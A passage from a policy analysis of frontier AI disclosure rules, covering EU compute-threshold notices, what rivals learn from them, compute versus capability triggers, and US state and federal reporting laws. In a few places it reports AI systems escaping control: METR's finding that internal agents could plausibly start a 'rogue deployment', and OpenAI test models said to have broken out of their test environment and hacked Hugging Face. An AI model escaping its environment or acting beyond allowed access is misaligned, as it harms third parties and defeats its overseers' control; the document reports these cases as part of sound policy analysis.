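The least realistic assumption is probably that a hidden model earns nothing until the company deploys it. Companies already use unreleased models for valuable work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". If a secret model speeds up research, the cheater's lead grows faster than the formula allows, and pacing needs a shorter lag. Another assumption is that hidden technology endangers nobody, but METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment". If cheating is dangerous from the first day, it is less tempting, which has the opposite effect. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

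A company also partly chooses how long the lag lasts. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. A company that wanted to pull ahead of its rivals could wait longer before releasing anything.

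Both papers also assume that everyone knows the hazard, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster to within a factor of two. In the example above, pacing is impossible when the hazard is 0.10 but secure at any lag when it is 0.20. Companies may disagree about the hazard too, and one that believes it is 0.09 will race however quickly its rivals report.

The results about lags cover only two firms, and the frontier has more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both their total speed and the risk of catastrophe. The model is static, but extra firms would probably also make pacing harder to sustain, because there are more of them to watch and any one could break away.

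More firms also mean more false alarms. Neither paper allows for these, since the firms in their models may get news late but never get false news. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess. Suppose each firm reports every three months, and each report has a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting a breakaway. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 55% with two firms and 87% with five. If a single alarm sets off a permanent race, as in the strategy that sustains pacing at intermediate hazards, restraint probably won't last long. Firms could wait for a second report before reacting, but that would lengthen the lag.

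Finally, the longest tolerable lag may shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect the breach would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. The scenario is invented, but any fixed reporting deadline could become too slow in the same way if computing power keeps growing.

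Gan also includes the cost of monitoring, counting only money and other resources, and finds that the agreement can last almost 19 months in the main example and almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Gan leaves out this risk, and so do Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms can watch each other's progress without learning anything worth copying.

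## What a notice that a threshold was crossed tells rivals

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm that wants to hold back needs little more than a prompt signal of whether its rival has broken away. The EU's AI Act requires a somewhat similar signal, a notice when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects most of these notices around the time training begins. Competitors can't currently see them. If they could, they would learn a good deal from the date of a leading company's notice, but little from the fact that the company had crossed the threshold.

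### From a planned run to a notice

Article 51 of the Act classifies a model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of models in this class have extra duties. Nobody can check a model's capabilities before it exists, so the law uses the compute threshold instead.

The current text of *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

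A notice can be due months before a model crosses the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask companies to estimate total training compute before the run starts and, if the estimate is over the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. A company with a lower estimate must keep tracking its compute in case the total reaches the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

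The invented company with the unreleased model would have needed about seven and a half months to run its 2 × 10^26 operations on ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, its notice was due around the start of that period.

The European Commission suggests two ways to make the estimate. One is to multiply the number of chips (N), the running time in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the average share of that speed in use (U):

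C = N × L × H × U

If a company runs 20,000 chips for 100 days, each at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is 6.9 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). Compute can also be estimated from the model's design. For many large language models, it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By this formula, a model with 400 billion parameters and 29 trillion tokens needs about 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

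The total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the company throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the true total for the run on 20,000 chips could be between 4.8 and 9.0 × 10^25.

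### Contesting the label

A company can argue in its notice that its model doesn't belong in the class despite passing the threshold, usually by showing that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The company should then include actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture and the number of parameters. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because safeguards reduce a risk that the model still poses. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the duties end, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

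The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the copy of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a developer fails to send a required notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer.

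A rival would learn more from these decisions than from an ordinary notice. If the Commission accepts a company's argument, it has usually concluded that the model isn't among the most advanced, which is reassuring news for whoever is in front. If it designates a model with little training compute, the model may be as capable as the leaders' models. (It may also just have a lot of users.)

### The missing list

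Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. There is no deadline for the first version, and the Commission had apparently not published one by early December 2026. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's web page for companies, explains how to submit notices through a confidential system called EU SEND but doesn't mention a list.

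So rivals have no list to read yet. The Act requires a list of models but doesn't settle whether the entries would include dates or compute figures. It is also unclear whether the Commission would name a model still in training, since the company could argue that the model's existence is a trade secret.

The rules on notices barely changed in 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the AI Act that year but not Article 52, and according to the National Law Review, the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The main change was that on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

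The threshold is still 10^25, although France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, MLex). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). It had also put off work on the criteria for designating models, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

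### What the regulator knows

The Commission's AI Office, which handles the notices, knows far more than any competitor. It gets the compute figure, the method behind it and, if the company contests the label, forecasts of the model's abilities. It has also held regular technical talks with the companies since 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the office isn't satisfied with the talks, it can now demand information or access to a model.

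The office soon used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers received them, but the Commission didn't publish the full list, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

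| What someone could learn | AI Office | Rival, with no public list | Rival, with a promptly updated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Yes, often before training | No | Yes |
| When the company knew this | Within two weeks | No | Roughly, by checking the list often |
| How much compute the company plans to use | Yes, to within 30% | No | No |
| How capable the model should be | If the company contests the label or the office asks | No | No |

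The last column assumes that the Commission would list unreleased models and publish only their names. The rest of the calculation is about a rival in that column.

### Measuring a yes or no

Information theory gives a way to measure how much such a rival would learn. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a reader gave an event a probability of p beforehand, news that it happened carries log₂(1/p) bits. Expected news therefore carries little information, and surprising news carries a lot. The average over both possible answers is

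H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Rival's prior probability of a crossing | Bits if a notice appears | Bits if none ever appears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

If a rival already puts the probability of a notice at 0.95, seeing whether one appears gives it about 0.29 bits of information on average. Three-quarters of that average comes from the unlikely case in which no notice appears. A notice gives the rival only 0.07 bits.

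The leading developers are now at the bottom of this table or below it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the European threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports secondhand that the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by May 2026. A competitor would therefore learn essentially nothing from a notice that Google's next model would pass 10^25 FLOP.

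Rivals would learn more from each notice if the threshold were higher, though there would be fewer notices. The European Commission says it may adjust the value so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. Suppose it chose 10^27, and a competitor thought there was an even chance that a given rival's next run would be that large. A notice would then give the competitor one full bit of information and show that the rival was at or near the frontier. A threshold that better singled out the most advanced models, as the regulator wants, could also let rivals learn more from a public list.

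### The date carries more

After a while, rivals learn nothing new from the fact that a developer has crossed the threshold, but they still learn from the date of each crossing. The Commission treats each large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds a model's general abilities, as the start of a new model, so a developer that first crossed the 10^25 threshold years ago must still send a notice for every new run of that size.

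Suppose a rival is sure that a company will cross the threshold this year but thinks any week is equally likely. A notice that places the crossing in a two-week window narrows 26 possible windows to one, which gives the rival log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits of information. A notice that gives only the quarter provides log₂(4), or 2 bits. If the rival was instead 95% sure that the company would cross, the two-week date gives over 60 times as much information as the news that it crossed at all.

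These figures depend on what the reader already knew. A competitor that has been following chip deliveries and job advertisements may already know which quarter the crossing fell in. In that case, the two-week notice gives it only 2.7 bits of information, and the quarterly notice gives it none.

For a leading developer, the date of the crossing is also close to the date training began. A run of 10^27 operations takes about 116 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it passes the 10^25 threshold on the second day. Even a run of 10^26 operations passes it a tenth of the way through. A notice based on the company's plans may come slightly earlier. A rival that could see the notice would know that a new model was coming months before anyone outside the company could try it.

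A rival wouldn't know when the model would be finished, because the name and date don't show the size of the run. The compute figure would help, though less than its two digits suggest. Only about seven ranges as wide as the permitted error fit between 10^25 and 10^27. If they are all equally likely, the figure gives the rival just under 3 bits of information.

Some notice dates would not reveal how far along a model was. When the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, companies had the same two weeks to notify whether their qualifying model was already planned, in training, or finished but not yet on the market. A notice from the middle of that month shows only that the company met the deadline.

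### What silence reveals

When reporting is compulsory, a company's silence is evidence that it had nothing to report. If reporting were voluntary, the company might have other reasons to say nothing. The evidence is weaker the more runs there are that cross the threshold without rivals seeing a notice.

Suppose a competitor thinks there is an 80% chance that a company has started a large run, and then finds no entry on an up-to-date public list. If every large run leads to an entry, the probability falls to zero. If one run in ten doesn't, Bayes' rule gives

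(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 29%.

If half of all runs don't, the competitor should still put the chance at 67%, which isn't much lower than before.

Under the European rules, many runs might go unreported. The biggest gap is for models that a company doesn't plan to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Huxiu commentary argues that this leaves dangerous test models in a legal gray area. Its example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market at least when it is essential to a product or service sold in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. Using a secret model only to speed up a company's own research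 might not count.

A developer can also make a lot of progress without starting a new pre-training run, and the European Commission treats the result as the same model, however much the developer improves it and whatever name it sells it under. When a developer distills one model into another, the parent's compute doesn't count toward the new model's total. If the company keeps the parent for internal research, there may be no notice for either model. Some companies may also break the rule.

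Outsiders have already tried to identify missing disclosures under a neighboring rule, Article 53, which requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers found 39 summaries and thought 20 more should exist. They had to leave out models whose developers have until August 2027 to comply, but they could at least start from models that were on sale. Nobody outside a company can list the training runs that should have led to a notice, so a missing notice would be much harder to spot than a missing summary.

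The absence of a notice would be most useful to companies trying to pace each other by agreeing not to start a training run above some size. Each month without a notice would be modest evidence that the others were keeping to the deal. A limit of 10^25 wouldn't work, because developers routinely cross it. The limit would have to be larger than anything they were already training, and the notices would have to reach the other companies or an inspector who could alert them.

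### When a notice means that a rival is close

A leading company can't learn from a bare notice at 10^25 operations that a rival is close, which is the information that causes harm in the static race models. If the company is training with 10^27 operations, it learns only that the rival plans to use at least a hundredth as much, so the rival could be a serious competitor or a minor one. A startup planning its own first run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would learn more from the same notice by another startup, particularly if it had thought the other was far behind. A bare notice reveals that a rival is close only when the threshold is near the reader's own position and the reader didn't already expect the crossing.

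The date in a notice can show that a rival is close even when both companies' runs are far above the threshold. Suppose a company began its own run in week 20 of the year and would consider a rival close if its run began within four weeks before or after that. It expects the rival to begin a run of similar size but has no idea when. Nine of the year's 52 weeks qualify, so before any notice the chance that the rival is close is 17%. A notice that dates the rival's run to weeks 20 and 21 raises this to 100%. A notice that gives only the second quarter raises it to 69%, because nine of that quarter's 13 weeks qualify. If the company had started in week 26 instead, only five of the quarter's weeks would qualify, and the same notice would raise the chance only to 38%.

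A rival can learn from the notice when a model is coming, but it must also guess the size of the run to estimate how good the model will be. Two runs that begin in the same week may differ a hundredfold in compute, and even equal compute doesn't guarantee equal capability.

A list with prompt entries would therefore help both companies that want to pace each other and those that want to race. It would show that a rival had started a run while there was still time to respond, and it would let two close competitors discover how evenly matched they were. The Commission could prevent the second effect by listing models only at release, but then a breakaway would stay hidden throughout training. Quarterly updates seem like a mediocre compromise, because they could reveal a breakaway up to three months late and, in the example, would still raise the apparent chance of a close rival from 17% to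 69%.

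## Whether compute thresholds still track capability

A company that learns how much compute a rival is using still has to guess how good the rival's model will be, and that guess is harder now than when lawmakers chose their thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, so some of the world's most capable models may not count as frontier models under these laws.

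### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers chose compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's law relies on this. A company there becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

Compute is also hard to dispute, because an inspector can compare the reported total with purchase records and electricity bills. If a law instead applied to "highly capable" models, the company and the regulator could argue about which tests to use, how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, and what score should count. Those arguments are getting harder to settle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that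 the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### What the count leaves out

The number of operations in a training run doesn't show how well the company used them. Better algorithms and cleaner data can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

The total also hides how the company divided the work between pretraining and later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3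 but scored 137 to o3's 149. (The test conditions varied, so small gaps may mean little.)

Progress sped up at about the time companies turned to these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

Finally, training compute excludes the computation used to run a model after training. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model with 400 billion parameters each write 10 million tokens while working on one problem. Together they might solve a problem that a single copy could not, using about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold.

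### Which models the 10^26 laws miss

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification from an Anthropic colleague that Kaplan's figure already includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California's broad definition counts those stages too, so applying it doesn't bring these models back over the threshold.

Anthropic probably remains under the law, because a single large enough training run makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote "most", and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that the largest Claude models did use more than 10^26 operations. But California requires the public report at release, the confidential summaries about internal use and the reports of dangerous incidents only for frontier models. A company could release a model close to the state of the art without owing any of these. It might publish a safety report anyway, but the state couldn't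 require one.

Rivals therefore learn less from the absence of a release report. If every strong model required one, a model without a report would probably be weak. Now such a model may be strong but efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold.

The result also depends on how a law treats models built from other models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the computing used for later material changes, so a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would cross the state's threshold if its developer used another 5 × 10^25 to improve it. But a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's model probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition is based on the computing power that company itself used or means to use.

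Distillation looks like a bigger gap, as it is in Europe. If a company distills a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations into a smaller one that takes 3 × 10^25, California's counting rule doesn't clearly add the large model's compute to the smaller one's total. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuning separately. It set a lower compute threshold for fine-tuned models and covered them only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

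### How fast a threshold ages

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many different tests on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations is, after t years,

C(t) = 10^26 ÷ 6^t.

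The sixfold figure is uncertain, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below Europe's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

The company in the earlier example used 2 × 10^26 operations on its unreleased model. At the sixfold rate, a competitor could match that model in December 2027 with 3.3 × 10^25 operations. The competitor would have to notify the European Commission if it meant to sell the model in Europe, but California would not require a release report. A year later, it would need only 5.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold as well.

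These figures probably overstate how easily a small developer can catch up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. The leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a competitor has to discover, copy or buy them before it can use them.

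Even so, a fixed threshold tracks a fixed level of danger poorly. To track the same level of danger, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its value every year, and it would soon cover many small companies. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, already objects to a proposed American threshold of 10^25, arguing that it could burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an edge.

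If lawmakers want to cover only the leading developers, the threshold should track the compute those developers use, which might mean raising it. California seems to want this for companies, since its Department of Technology must consider how to keep "frontier developer" limited to those at the frontier. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. A model can be well behind the leaders and still be as dangerous as the best model of two years ago, so no single threshold will both cover only the leaders and cover dangerous models for long.

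### Revenue, users and dangerous capabilities

Revenue is the easiest alternative to check. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. When a developer crosses that threshold, competitors learn that it had high revenue last year, which the business press has probably already reported, but nothing about its next model. Revenue is also a weak test of danger, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would fall below the threshold.

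Some legislators prefer spending thresholds. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. If a company were covered, rivals would get a rough idea of its budget, but two companies with the same budget may build very different models.

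The number of users is a better guide than training compute to how many people a faulty model could harm. The EU's AI Act includes it among the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, and presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A rival would learn from this number only that the product was popular, and it could already try the product itself. But a user threshold would miss every model that a company keeps for its own staff.

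A rival would learn far more from findings of dangerous capability. On June 25, 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House. Under the bill, as described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover after consulting developers and other experts. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, and the department would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

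If a rival heard that a company had reported a model able to break into well-defended networks without help, the rival would learn about a specific ability within days of its discovery. If the rival's own model had reached the same point a month earlier, it would also know that the race was close. The reports would go to the government, but each additional reader in Congress could leak them.

Unlike a compute count, the bill's trigger lets a company report less by testing less, because the seven days start when the developer discovers the capability. The department could fix this only by also requiring tests, and it would then be arguing with the developer again about which tests to require.

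Still, a trigger tied to what models can do or have done might catch cases that current law misses. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's test models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the hack triggered no duty under California's law, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

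Other proposals would measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an expert-advised report to the governor calls for transparency about automated AI research and for the power to cap it. Kaplan wants to combine tests of a finished model with measures of its ability to escape monitoring and of AI's share in building new systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives the public a snapshot of that share. Rivals might find this number the most alarming of all because, unlike a capability score, it suggests how fast a company will move next.

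### Better triggers tell rivals more

A trigger that picks out the most capable models is useful to a regulator for the same reason that it is useful to a competitor. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's new model matches its own best one. The table uses invented crossing rates for three public triggers and updates that 30% by Bayes' rule:

| Trigger | Chance that a matching model crosses | Chance that a weaker model crosses | Competitor's estimate after a crossing | After no crossing |
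|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Training compute | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% |
| Tested capability | 90% | 5% | 89% | 4% |

The regulator cares about the crossing rates in the two middle columns. It misses half the models it most wants to see with the compute trigger and a tenth with the capability trigger. The competitor bases its estimates on the same two rates, so a more accurate trigger also makes a public crossing more revealing to the competitor.

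Reporting a dangerous ability reveals less to rivals if companies don't compete on that ability. A model's knowledge of pathogens may matter a lot to a regulator but very little to most customers, so a report about it needn't reveal who is ahead. A report on skill at hacking or AI research could reveal more, because those skills overlap with the coding ability that companies sell and use to build their next models.

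The more reliable solution is to keep it confidential when a model crosses a capability threshold, as the federal government may do with its classified test of cyber skills. A capability trigger would then give the regulator more accurate information than a compute threshold does, and competitors would learn nothing from it unless the information leaked.

Companies can undo that by publishing the information themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on that measure. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because each company measures loss on different text, and a limit on loss alone could push companies toward more reinforcement learning. But Kaplan also published capability scores, including those of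 three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. No state law would have required Anthropic to disclose that result to its competitors.

The compute statement may affect a different group of competitors. A company that had ruled out competing at the frontier because it assumed that would take 10^27 operations now knows that Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that. It doesn't know how Anthropic did this, but it may decide that trying to compete is worthwhile.

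## Reporting during development and reporting at release

A disclosure law has to set when each report is due as well as what triggers it. AI companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it, and a law can require a report at any point from the first plan to the release. The first American rule, a 2023 executive order, covered training runs that companies were still planning. Later state laws require much less before release, and companies give nearly all of that to the government in confidence.

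### The order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 applied to any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The company had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training runs. It also had to report who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how it protected them from theft. It had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful.

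Owners of very large computing clusters separately had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that was housed in a single data center, connected by a fast internal network, and in theory able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold needs 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40%. The government could therefore learn who was able to train a frontier model before anyone had planned one.

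Congress had passed no law on such reporting. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that the order directed the Commerce Department to use its powers under the Defense Production Act. That act dates from the Korean War and lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Rivals were not meant to see the reports. A company that submits information under the act can ask for confidentiality, and officials may then publish the information only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

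In September 2024 the department proposed making the reporting routine, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported to the bureau every quarter and answered its follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-team results, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*. They would also have included activities planned for the following six months. The bureau argued that it needed this information to make sure that the technology was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard for foreign adversaries to misuse.

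The quarterly reports never began. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the department had finalized its rule.

### California's timetable

California's duties start much later in a model's life. A developer doesn't have to tell the state when it plans, starts or finishes a training run. The first document about a new model is normally the confidential summary on internal use. The public report comes next, and the developer must publish it "before, or concurrently with" deployment, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, so the public duty adds little work.

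Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. To choose another schedule, the developer must inform the office in writing, but it doesn't need the office's agreement. The law also doesn't fix how often the developer must assess this risk. It requires the developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses the risk, and to follow it. If a framework provided for one assessment a year, the developer might have nothing new to summarize in most quarters.

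Dangerous incidents have firmer deadlines. The developer must report them to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

But the law counts theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, as an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, this law would not require the developer to report the theft to the state. The same condition probably helps explain why OpenAI had no duty to report that its test models had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

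The law's first year has produced little public evidence about what happens before release. Developers have published frameworks and release reports, but the large ones were mostly doing so already. There is no official total of incidents yet because the first report is due on January 1, 2027, and the summaries on internal use will stay confidential even then. Ziosi and co-authors, writing in November 2026, treat some basic questions as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. They also think California needs to do more to get enough information about serious incidents.

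The law has been more successful as a model for other states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, that developers should publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement about what they should report before release.

### New York and Illinois

New York requires the same frameworks and release reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but its rules for the period before release are somewhat stricter. A developer needs the agreement of the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

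New York also lets officials share more of what they receive than California does. California's law lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal use. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office pass both kinds of document to other government bodies. Its confidentiality clause exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting slip, and a court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, but a competitor's lawyers might argue that the summaries aren't exempt.

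Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by prolonging its investigation. Illinois also exempts more kinds of outside access from the release report than California, which exempts access only for development and evaluation. Under the Illinois bill as printed before final passage, a developer could also give outsiders a model for research without counting as having deployed it.

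The biggest difference is the yearly outside audit. The auditor must describe any important departures from the rules on frameworks, and the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because the report comes out yearly whether or not a model is released, a competitor might learn from it that a company had broken its own rules on internal models while the model involved was still secret.

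Illinois also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The employee gets monthly updates and the company's officers and directors get quarterly summaries, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. The public sees none of this, but the process makes it harder for executives to remain ignorant of a problem they would have to report.

### The bill in Congress

The federal FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have written the three states' approach to frontier models into federal law and added to it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence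 and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the narrower bill, H.R. 9925 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It covers only one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee.

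The bill copies the states' basic timetable but departs from their laws in several ways:

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the government agree to a schedule other than every three months? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must a developer report a theft of weights that injures nobody? | No | No | No | Yes |
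| Compulsory outside checks | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the biggest developers |
| First official report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 |

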